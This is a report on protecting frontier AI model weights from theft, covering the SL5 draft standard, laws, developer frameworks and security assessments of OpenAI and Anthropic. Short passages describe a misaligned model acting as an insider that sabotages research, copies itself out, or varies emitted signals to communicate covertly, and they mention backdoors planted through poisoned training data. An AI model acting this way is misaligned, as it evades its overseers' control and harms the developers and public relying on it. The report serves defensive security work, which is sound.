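Here p₀ is the yearly chance of theft without the measure, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss if a theft happens. Suppose a measure lowers the chance from 10% to 5%, a theft would cost the company $2 billion, and the measure costs $300 million a year in slower research. The measure saves the company an expected $100 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the company would refuse it. If the theft would also do $10 billion of harm to other people, the total expected saving is $600 million a year and the measure is worth having. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer that counts only its own losses will buy too little security.

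Nobody knows how likely the theft of model weights is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Meta's and Mistral's models leaked after the companies had deliberately shared them with outsiders. The absence of public cases is weak evidence that the danger from states is exaggerated, because their intrusions often go undiscovered for years.

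Another argument against heavy spending is that an attacker may gain little from theft. RUSI describes open-weight models as offering near-frontier capabilities to anyone who wants them. If they trail the best closed models by a few months, a thief gets only a few months' advantage, and protection that delays a developer's research by several months would not be worthwhile. Distillation further weakens the case for heavy spending because it lets attackers copy some of a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) expresses doubt that technical measures alone will deter it.

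This argument works for an ordinary commercial model but is much weaker for a dangerous one. Software companies may need those few months to fix the flaws a new model can find. The most capable models may also be unreleased, in which case the gap is wider than a comparison of public models suggests. Gekker and colleagues think theft could erase years of technological advantage. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of months for any single model, but more plausible if the thief also learns how to build the next ones.

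A developer can relax security rules that prove too strict, but it can't recall stolen weights. This favours acting early, especially as some protections take years to build. It doesn't justify unlimited spending, because developers can't recover lost research time either, and a careful developer might fall behind a careless one.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends different levels of security for different capabilities. For one capability, it says higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, given automated cyber-defence and society's ability to adapt. For another, it recommends substantially stronger security because a theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern powerful AI. Basing the level of security on what a model can do is sensible, provided the developer sets the level before training. Otherwise, the weights of a dangerous model will be on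 a less secure system while staff upgrade it.

SL3 is a reasonable minimum for frontier models because criminals and insiders are certain to exist, the experts mostly agreed on the measures, and RAND's schedule is short compared with the years that the higher levels may take. The case for going further depends on how much harm a particular model could do if a hostile state obtained it. Developers can reduce the burden of security with copy-resistant interfaces, which let them give fewer people access to the weights without stopping researchers' experiments.

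## What would it take to withstand the most capable states?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a draft standard in March 2026 for developers that want to go beyond SL3 and resist the most capable states. The draft mainly covers buildings, chips and staff, which take years to prepare.

### Who wrote the draft and what it guards against

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft with help from about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers and data centre operators. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that these people don't necessarily endorse the whole draft. The group began as a project of a US non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It is now a security lab prototyping mock SL5 data centres with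 frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. It updated the draft on 4 June 2026, but *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as version 0.1. The update still has 43 controls, and its threat model, architecture and open questions are unchanged.

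The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's strongest class, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The draft's main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. A model that can do such research may be worth more inside the company than as a product. The developer decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to count as "covered models". The draft's protections also extend to research code and to model inputs and outputs.

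In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argues that a rival that has caught up has more reason to sabotage. This is a reply to the argument against heavy spending on security that a thief gains only a few months' lead. Once AI speeds up its own development, a developer that loses weeks to sabotage might never regain its position. The draft therefore covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality.

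TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a study in which Gladstone AI, a consultancy, claims that an act of sabotage costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model as a possible insider, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. They expect most defences against states to help against such a model too, but this version has no measures designed specifically for one.

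### How the draft extends SP 800-53

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53 and an overlay shows them only what they have to add. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis published shortly before the draft, also recommends overlays on existing standards.

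The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 would need. The group plans to build the full overlay on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. An online *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the same standard and lets a developer add controls for further assumptions, such as "Distrust Construction Firms".

An overlay can fill the blanks that NIST leaves in a control, add guidance, or do both, without changing NIST's text. The table breaks two controls into their parts, with the blanks in italics.

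| | AC-4(15): detection of unsanctioned information | CM-7(5): authorised software |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's requirement | Check data moving between security domains for *unsanctioned information*, and block it under *a stated policy* | Identify *certain programs*, block all software except what is authorised, and review the list *at a set frequency* |
| What the draft puts in the blanks | Unsanctioned information means poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples | Nothing, so the developer chooses |
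| What the draft adds | Screen everything a model might take in, with stricter limits for riskier data | Beside covered weights, run only tested and signed code, and allow no interactive coding |

A security domain is a part of a system with its own security rules. NIST's examples of unsanctioned information include malicious code and information that shouldn't leave its source network. The draft fills in one blank in the control, which extends it to a web page written to plant a backdoor. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

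Under related controls, all outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it there, and people review what the tools flag. Data that fails stays in quarantine. The developer keeps samples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the screening tool checked each piece of data, so that it can repeat the check when the tool improves.

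The added guidance for CM-7(5) addresses a weakness of allow-lists on research clusters, where approving Python in effect approves any script. The draft bans interactive coding wherever covered weights are present. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal activity would have to write the program elsewhere and submit it for testing and signing before running it beside the weights. Any bug fix would go through the same process. Experiments that AI models write and run don't need full human review, but they run in confined machines away from the weights.

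### The network and the weight enclaves

The draft describes two areas, one inside the other. The outer area, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Encrypted links can join several sites within it, including an office in San Francisco. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves inside this network hold the covered models and every system that reads the models' weights directly. Training, inference and fine-tuning all happen in these enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

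Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, which is meant to prevent the theft of weights even if nobody notices the attempt. To stay under the cap, a developer could remove the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or let the covered model write only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. The draft gives no figure for the cap and acknowledges that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need.

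An isolated network would make engineers somewhat less productive, because they would lose direct access to online documentation, outside code and outside AI tools. An AI developer can partly make up for this by running its own models inside the network.

The SL5 Network has no systems that the public can reach, so a developer couldn't serve ordinary customers from it. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether inference could continue at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate kind of building for running finished models at SL5. The design would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

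RAND thinks developers could build such centres today with proven technology. Its 2024 study called SL5 "currently not possible", as Anthropic (2026) points out, but the new proposal covers a much narrower task. The centres would have fixed software and limited connectivity, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The proposal doesn't solve the problem for researchers who train models, because they change their software constantly.

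### Shielded rooms and accelerators

The draft's requirements for buildings draw on the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Every part of the SL5 Network, including the desks where researchers use it, must be in a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. The zone has no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Only people with permission can enter, through two interlocking doors.

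The racks that hold covered models need their own shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Equipment gives off faint signals as it works, and a state may be able to reconstruct data from them. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary these signals to communicate with the outside. They haven't settled whether every rack needs shielding this strong.

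The draft requires an accelerator that stays secure even when its host machine is compromised. Such a chip would handle data in this order:

1. It receives the data in encrypted form.
2. It closes part of its memory to the host, which cannot reverse the decision.
3. It decrypts the data and does the calculation, running only signed code.
4. It encrypts the result, and only then reopens the memory.

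Accelerators would also verify each other before exchanging data and encrypt the links between them. An accelerator might erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Before accepting a delivery, the developer would test a sample of the chips to confirm, for example, that they reject unsigned code.

Hardware suppliers would face similar scrutiny. The draft applies NIST's supply chain guidance, which includes inspecting critical parts with X-rays and extending security requirements to a supplier's own suppliers. TIME reports that many critical data centre components come mostly or only from China. So a developer can't always choose a supplier it trusts more. The draft allows other safeguards where the market offers too little choice.

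### Five tiers of staff

The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and critical systems. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of weights.

Everyone fills in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and custodians also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Operations on weights need dual authorisation, with at least one SenL-5 custodian taking part.

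The rule for entering Red Zones could be hard to apply. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. The SL5 Network can only be accessed from inside Red Zones, so a researcher who used it for ordinary work would need either the highest clearance or a custodian nearby all day. Read literally, the rule means clearing hundreds of researchers as weight custodians, which defeats the purpose of having five levels. A later version could fix this by lowering the requirement for rooms from which nobody can reach the weights.

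### What is new for AI

Governments have protected secrets from each other for decades, and much of the draft adapts what they learned.

| Area | Established high-security practice | What the draft adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections | Enclaves for weights, with an outbound cap based on the size of the model |
| Buildings | Shielded rooms and guarded entrances | Protection against signals that a model might send deliberately |
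| Chips | Secure start-up and protected storage for keys | Accelerators that exclude their host and check all code they run |
| Staff | Government clearances | Private vetting tied to access to covered models |
| Supply chain | Checks on suppliers and parts | Training data treated as a supply that may carry an attack |

The Foundation for American Innovation explains why established practice isn't enough for training clusters. Ordinary defences concentrate on traffic entering or leaving a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, at volumes that monitoring tools may be unable to inspect. The enclave design partly avoids this problem because staff can concentrate on the much smaller flow of traffic across its boundary.

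The Foundation also warns about the management network, which operators use to start machines and update their built-in software. An intruder there could spread through the whole cluster. The Foundation recommends isolating this network and giving it the strictest protection, but none of the draft's 43 controls specifically covers it.

### Questions the authors leave open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. A company may consult only sources that are lawfully open to private employers, so it can't check job applicants against an intelligence agency's files. For that access, it may need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement, or a new law. Employment law also limits monitoring in some US states, including California and Illinois. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how to screen people who aren't US citizens.

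Simply adopting government clearances would create other problems. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart called the US process too slow for the industry, which employs many non-citizens in technical roles, some of whom it couldn't replace. Thiergart also expected strict compartmentalisation to reduce productivity too much and doubted that top engineers would move to a remote desert site. Gekker and colleagues likewise call for vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

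The draft requires developers to screen for hostile data, but acknowledges that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Suppose an attacker publishes 25,000 poisoned pages and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 250 would be enough to plant a simple backdoor, going by the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Human review can't easily solve this, because filters also flag harmless documents. If a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a billion harmless documents, a reviewer who checked 500 a day would need 2,000 working days to clear them. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead. Staging is still useful because it gives a developer one place to apply better filters when they exist, but for now it can't guarantee clean training data.

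The third major question is whether a training run can span several sites. Accelerators that train a model together normally exchange updates every few seconds, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the weights, so a cap that delays the theft of weights for months would delay each exchange just as long. The draft requires larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks. As a speculative example, it suggests that some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) might work with one exchange a day.

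They would reconsider this rule if someone showed that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Until then, a developer that wants SL5 should assume that each training run must fit in one building. The power and space available at one site therefore limit the size of the run.

The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, which a government would normally do, and asks whether such a certificate means much. The record of self-assessment in US health care and defence contracting suggests the certificate would be weak evidence without an outside inspection.

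### Who would have to help

RAND concluded that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited this conclusion in February 2026 when it explained why it would no longer promise to meet the highest security requirements alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

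The objection is reasonable, because a company can't give itself access to intelligence files, and if only one company isolated its network, it would bear costs that its rivals avoided. But the objection doesn't justify waiting, since a developer can write chip requirements and design a building without anyone's permission. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, personnel and facility measures together. Like the task force, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, wants to give developers an option they can use if it becomes strategically important.

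The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth among their priorities for AI security. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage, which they ranked above every technical protection. Deterrence would complement SL5, which isn't expected to stop every operation.

### What has to start early

The 2028 or 2029 target may be too late for the draft's main use case. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and in September 2026 the company was still aiming for March 2028. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. That would mean between January 2027 and January 2028. If SL5 became available at the end of 2029, it would come 21 months after OpenAI's target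 date.

The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks automated AI research will probably come before SL5 on the default path. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but are less sure how much full automation would accelerate AI or create severe risks. Their uncertainty is a reason to prepare for SL5 without yet imposing its daily restrictions on researchers.

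Some preparations can't wait for better evidence:

- **Buildings.** A Red Zone's barrier has to be continuous, and the draft wants its radio shielding designed into the construction as far as practicable. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told TIME that dozens of data centre sites could end up as "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary level.
- **Accelerators.** Chip makers have to include the security features before they send a design for manufacture. A developer that asks afterwards has to wait for a later generation. If tamper resistance against states takes 18 months to four years, as the firms cited by Gekker and colleagues estimated, work that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Only the faster part of that range meets the task force's target.
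- **Staff.** A developer needs investigators, rules that comply with employment law, and enough cleared people to work in pairs at all hours. If it needs a new law or classified contracts for vetting, it can't control how long they take.

A developer has more time for software measures, because it can introduce signed code, allow-lists and dual authorisation on the systems it already has, and RAND's schedule for SL3 is measured in months. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals, so the work would be useful even if the developer never put SL5 into operation.

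The six-month activation period starts only once the long preparations are complete. To have SL5 in force by March 2028, a developer would have to decide to activate it by September 2027, and by then the building would have to be finished, the chips installed and the custodians vetted. A developer that can't meet that date for training could start with the kind of inference centre RAND proposes, which needs no new technology and would let its staff practise working under these restrictions.

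## What is required of developers, and how well protected are they in practice?

The main laws on frontier AI require large developers to protect their weights, or to publish how they do it. Each developer still decides which attackers to defend against, and some don't name any. The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are close to being able to stop organised criminals, but not the most capable states.

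### What the laws ask for

The European Union imposes the broadest duty. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce this from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

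The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, indicates what "adequate" might mean. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. Under the Code's security commitment, a signatory lists the attackers it intends to stop, which must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects. It then keeps a register of every place that holds weights, encrypts the weights, restricts and monitors access to them, and has outside reviewers check its security. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

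SL3 is meant to stop roughly these attackers. State attackers count only if the company expects them, but a developer that publicly calls state hackers a national security problem could hardly claim not to expect them. METR (2025) wrote an example company framework based mainly on the Code, with model wording and placeholders. A company could copy most of such a document in a day, but choosing which attackers to defend against and stopping them is harder.

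California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by publishing a framework with weak protections and following it.

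Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or injury. This leaves a large gap, because a developer whose best model is stolen does not have to report the theft under that heading if nobody has yet been killed or injured.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed required developers to report the theft of model weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that aligned much of it with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

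| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires for weights | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Adequate cybersecurity | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the Act | A stated security goal and measures to meet it | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published framework, which the developer must follow | Internal and external parties |
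| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Similar to California's |

Federal agencies mainly offered developers guidance in 2026, such as the voluntary practices for training AI agents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing threat information, strengthening defences and penalising those who illicitly extract capabilities from American models. Its recommendations aren't binding, and its findings concern distillation more than stolen weights. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in December that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal.

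### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy's "ASL-3" is Anthropic's own set of protections and differs from RAND's SL3.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
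| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Research on extreme security, and central logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

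In November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in the last row, based on what it expects from future models. According to Anthropic's own recommendation, the industry now needs security of roughly SL4, but Anthropic has not promised in its own plan to reach that level.

Anthropic won't commit to SL4 unilaterally because its competitors might not follow. It does promise to delay its work if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that any competitors who will soon have one already contain the risk. Both are hard to establish from outside because rivals keep their unreleased models and their defences secret, so the promise is unlikely to take effect often.

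Anthropic's near-term goals are more concrete. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres to the list because it is building more of its own. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon. It had not put comparable effort into physical controls. Anthropic had written that fully automated research was plausible as early as the start of 2027, several months before its target date for the security improvements.

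Publishing these goals does not by itself allow California to penalise Anthropic for missing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

### What the other developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also tie stronger security to more dangerous capabilities. The table uses the versions of their frameworks from 2025.

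| Framework | Trigger | What the company promises | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Controls such as least privilege, monitoring and independent audits. At "critical", a halt until it has defined a sufficient standard | No class of attacker |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A separate critical level for each dangerous capability | Security generally aligned with SL2 for weapons and hacking, and with SL3 or SL4 for AI research | RAND's classes, by way of its levels |
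| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "High" or "critical" risk of catastrophic harm from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons | Access for a small team, with protection against hacking and exfiltration. At "critical", a halt to development | No class of attacker |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to check because it refers, though loosely, to an outside scale. OpenAI lists sensible controls, but a reader can't tell from the list whether those controls are supposed to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Meta promises protection at the critical level only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company to judge how much protection is enough.

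Competition also weakens these promises. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind notes that its measures have much less value if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asked eight experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index of December 2025. They used 35 indicators, which cover conduct as well as documents. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D.

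Both scores cover far more than security and predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. They are useful for comparing how clearly companies commit themselves, but they are weak evidence of whether a thief could get the weights, because a company could score well with a detailed document and poor security. In the SaferAI ranking, Meta scores above Google DeepMind although Meta names no attackers at all, which shows how little weight a general score gives to this question.

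### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy was that the company should be highly protected against weight theft by most attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees.

On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic gave two reasons related to weapons. It feared large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also argued that only a few employees could steal the weights, so they didn't change the risk much.

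The first reason does not apply if a thief publishes the weights. That would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and the developer could not fix this the way it can fix a jailbreak. The second reason is stronger for accidental contact with bad actors than for recruitment, since a state needs to recruit only one of those few employees.

In late 2025, critics argued that Anthropic was probably failing to meet even the narrower standard. Its models run in data centres owned by cloud companies, whose staff can access the machines. The standard exempted sophisticated insiders, but the policy defined insiders as Anthropic's own employees, so the exemption did not cover a cloud company's engineers. Theft of the weights by such a company, or by a few of its senior people, would be corporate espionage, which the standard was meant to stop. The critics doubted that Anthropic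 could be highly protected against a company that owns the machines.

A member of Anthropic's staff replied that, as far as they could tell, the company was highly protected against every group the standard covered, including partners' employees who can physically reach machines but have no authorised access to weights. They described this as an impression, and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They also pointed out, fairly, that leaving an attacker out of the standard doesn't mean the company would be unconcerned about a theft by that attacker.

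The disagreement is about how well confidential computing protects the weights. It should keep partners' administrators from reading them remotely, but it may not stop someone who opens the machine. Anthropic could still be right if all its partners' machines use such protection and if guards, cameras and two-person rules prevent physical attacks. Settling the dispute would require inspecting the partners' sites, and neither side could offer results from such an inspection.

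Anthropic's 2026 policy has made the question less pressing but hasn't answered it. The company now "hopes and expects" to remain highly protected against most attackers, but says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. Critics will find it harder to show that Anthropic has broken a promise with this wording.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the security of model weights. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers.

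Anthropic's admissions about its own weaknesses are credible because making them is clearly against its interests. Its claim about other developers is less credible, because the company can't inspect their networks and looks better if none of them has done more.

Besides the limits on outbound traffic and the allow-list of programs, the ten controls listed in the appendix include two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, device checks, separate network segments and central monitoring for unusual activity. These largely match what Anthropic said it planned in October 2024, when it named ISO 27001 and SLSA as models for parts of the programme. The 2024 plan also included decoys such as fake model weights, which alert staff when an intruder touches them, and sweeps for listening devices. The plan was not binding, but the appendix lists only highlights, so controls missing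 from it may still exist.

Anthropic said that theft will become harder to prevent because its defences against distillation create an incentive to steal model weights, it is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences.

The same report revealed an unreleased system, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than the best model Anthropic then offered customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release it externally. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in models' abilities. thezvi objects that Anthropic still protects this model only to ASL-3, even though its theft would be extremely bad.

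The objection is sound, because stealing an unreleased model gives a thief a longer lead than stealing a public one. Anthropic's policy ties protection to what a model can do, and Anthropic had judged that Model 2 crossed no threshold requiring more protection. But it made that judgement with tests it considered less reliable than before, which is a reason to increase protection.

### The December 2026 assessments

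On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah, which carried Reuters' summary, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify the report. The summaries of the story don't identify who carried out the assessments, when they took place, or whether the assessors tested the companies' defences or read their documents.

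Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that news outlets reported. Anthropic told the newspaper that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government, according to Protothema. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and imposed strict limits on the computers its developers use. When announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it.

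Anthropic's own account supports the rating's upper limit, because a company that doesn't claim to stop determined states is not at SL4. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has got much further. The lower limit is less certain. SL3 is also meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover sophisticated ones. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall slightly short of SL3, which would fit both the newspaper's wording and Rosen's. The public evidence on OpenAI consists of two anonymous sources and one expert.

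"At or just below SL3" is also an improvement. In 2024, hardly any developer had carried out the main steps that RAND considered urgent. Two and a half years later, the leading companies appear to be near the level that RAND says should stop organised crime, though their models have become far more valuable to states in the same period.

### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of stolen frontier weights as of December 2025, and ynet notes that the Financial Times story contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models. The known leaks began with people who had received the weights legitimately. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive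 blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

Two other cases show that security incidents can be serious even when no model weights are stolen. In 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual and had not taken customer information. The public found out more than a year later, from people who had been told inside the company.

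The other case involved an insider at Google, one of the world's best-defended companies. Over about a year from 2022 to 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material on the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. The methods were simple. Ding pasted the text into a notes application on a company laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped Ding avoid immediate detection. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if Ding was working there while Ding was in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

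The absence of known thefts of frontier weights is some evidence that criminals haven't stolen them, since criminals tend to sell or publish what they steal. It is much weaker evidence that states haven't, and companies in most cases don't have to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

### How an outsider could check

The usual ISO and SOC 2 documents may not cover the machines that matter for protecting the weights, so a convincing check has to start from the weights. Nuclear power offers the most useful comparison among the seven US compliance programmes in the RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the attackers that a power plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from an insider. It tests each plant at least once every three years with a mock attack by a trained team. The details stay secret, but the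 commission reports to Congress how many exercises it held and how the plants did overall.

An AI version would need the same parts. A regulator, or an independent body that developers accept, would choose an attacker to simulate, for example ten professionals with $1 million and several months. The testers would try to steal a dummy checkpoint from the developer's network, starting once as outsiders and once with an ordinary employee's account. They would record whether they succeeded, how much data they extracted and how long the staff took to notice. Inspectors would also visit cloud partners' data centres, which would settle the argument about ASL-3.

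One successful defence is weak evidence that the weights are secure. Suppose a team of this kind has a 20% chance of stealing the weights in each attempt. A developer with weaknesses this serious would still withstand three independent attempts about half the time (0.8³, or 51%). Testers would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Since nobody can afford 14 such operations a year, testers learn more by giving the team a head start, such as a stolen password or a list of servers, and examining each layer of security separately.

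Outside review of AI companies exists in a limited form. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's February report. For its earlier review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where secret evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers could tell what they had to take on trust. The same procedure could work for the security of model weights, but that review covered the automation of research, not weight security.

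Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish criticism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, approves the reviewers and can request further reviews. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic has declared the threshold met, but based on future models, so it could argue that no model in the next report, due by February 2027, counts. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work.

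Evaluators inside a company could see more. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also called for outsiders to examine developers' internal systems. These evaluators would mainly assess models and safeguards, so their teams would need security specialists to judge how well weights are protected. The teams would also need good security of their own, because each outsider with deep access gives attackers another person to bribe or hack.

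### What secrecy keeps from view

Developers are justified in keeping some details secret, such as the exact limit on outbound traffic or a list of servers that lack monitoring. But outsiders also don't know what caveats Anthropic removed from its descriptions of six controls, how many people and programs can read the weights, or on what terms cloud partners' staff work near them. Less is public about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, none of which has published anything as detailed as Anthropic's August appendix. Anthropic attracts the most criticism because it discloses the most, which gives the others little reason to disclose more.

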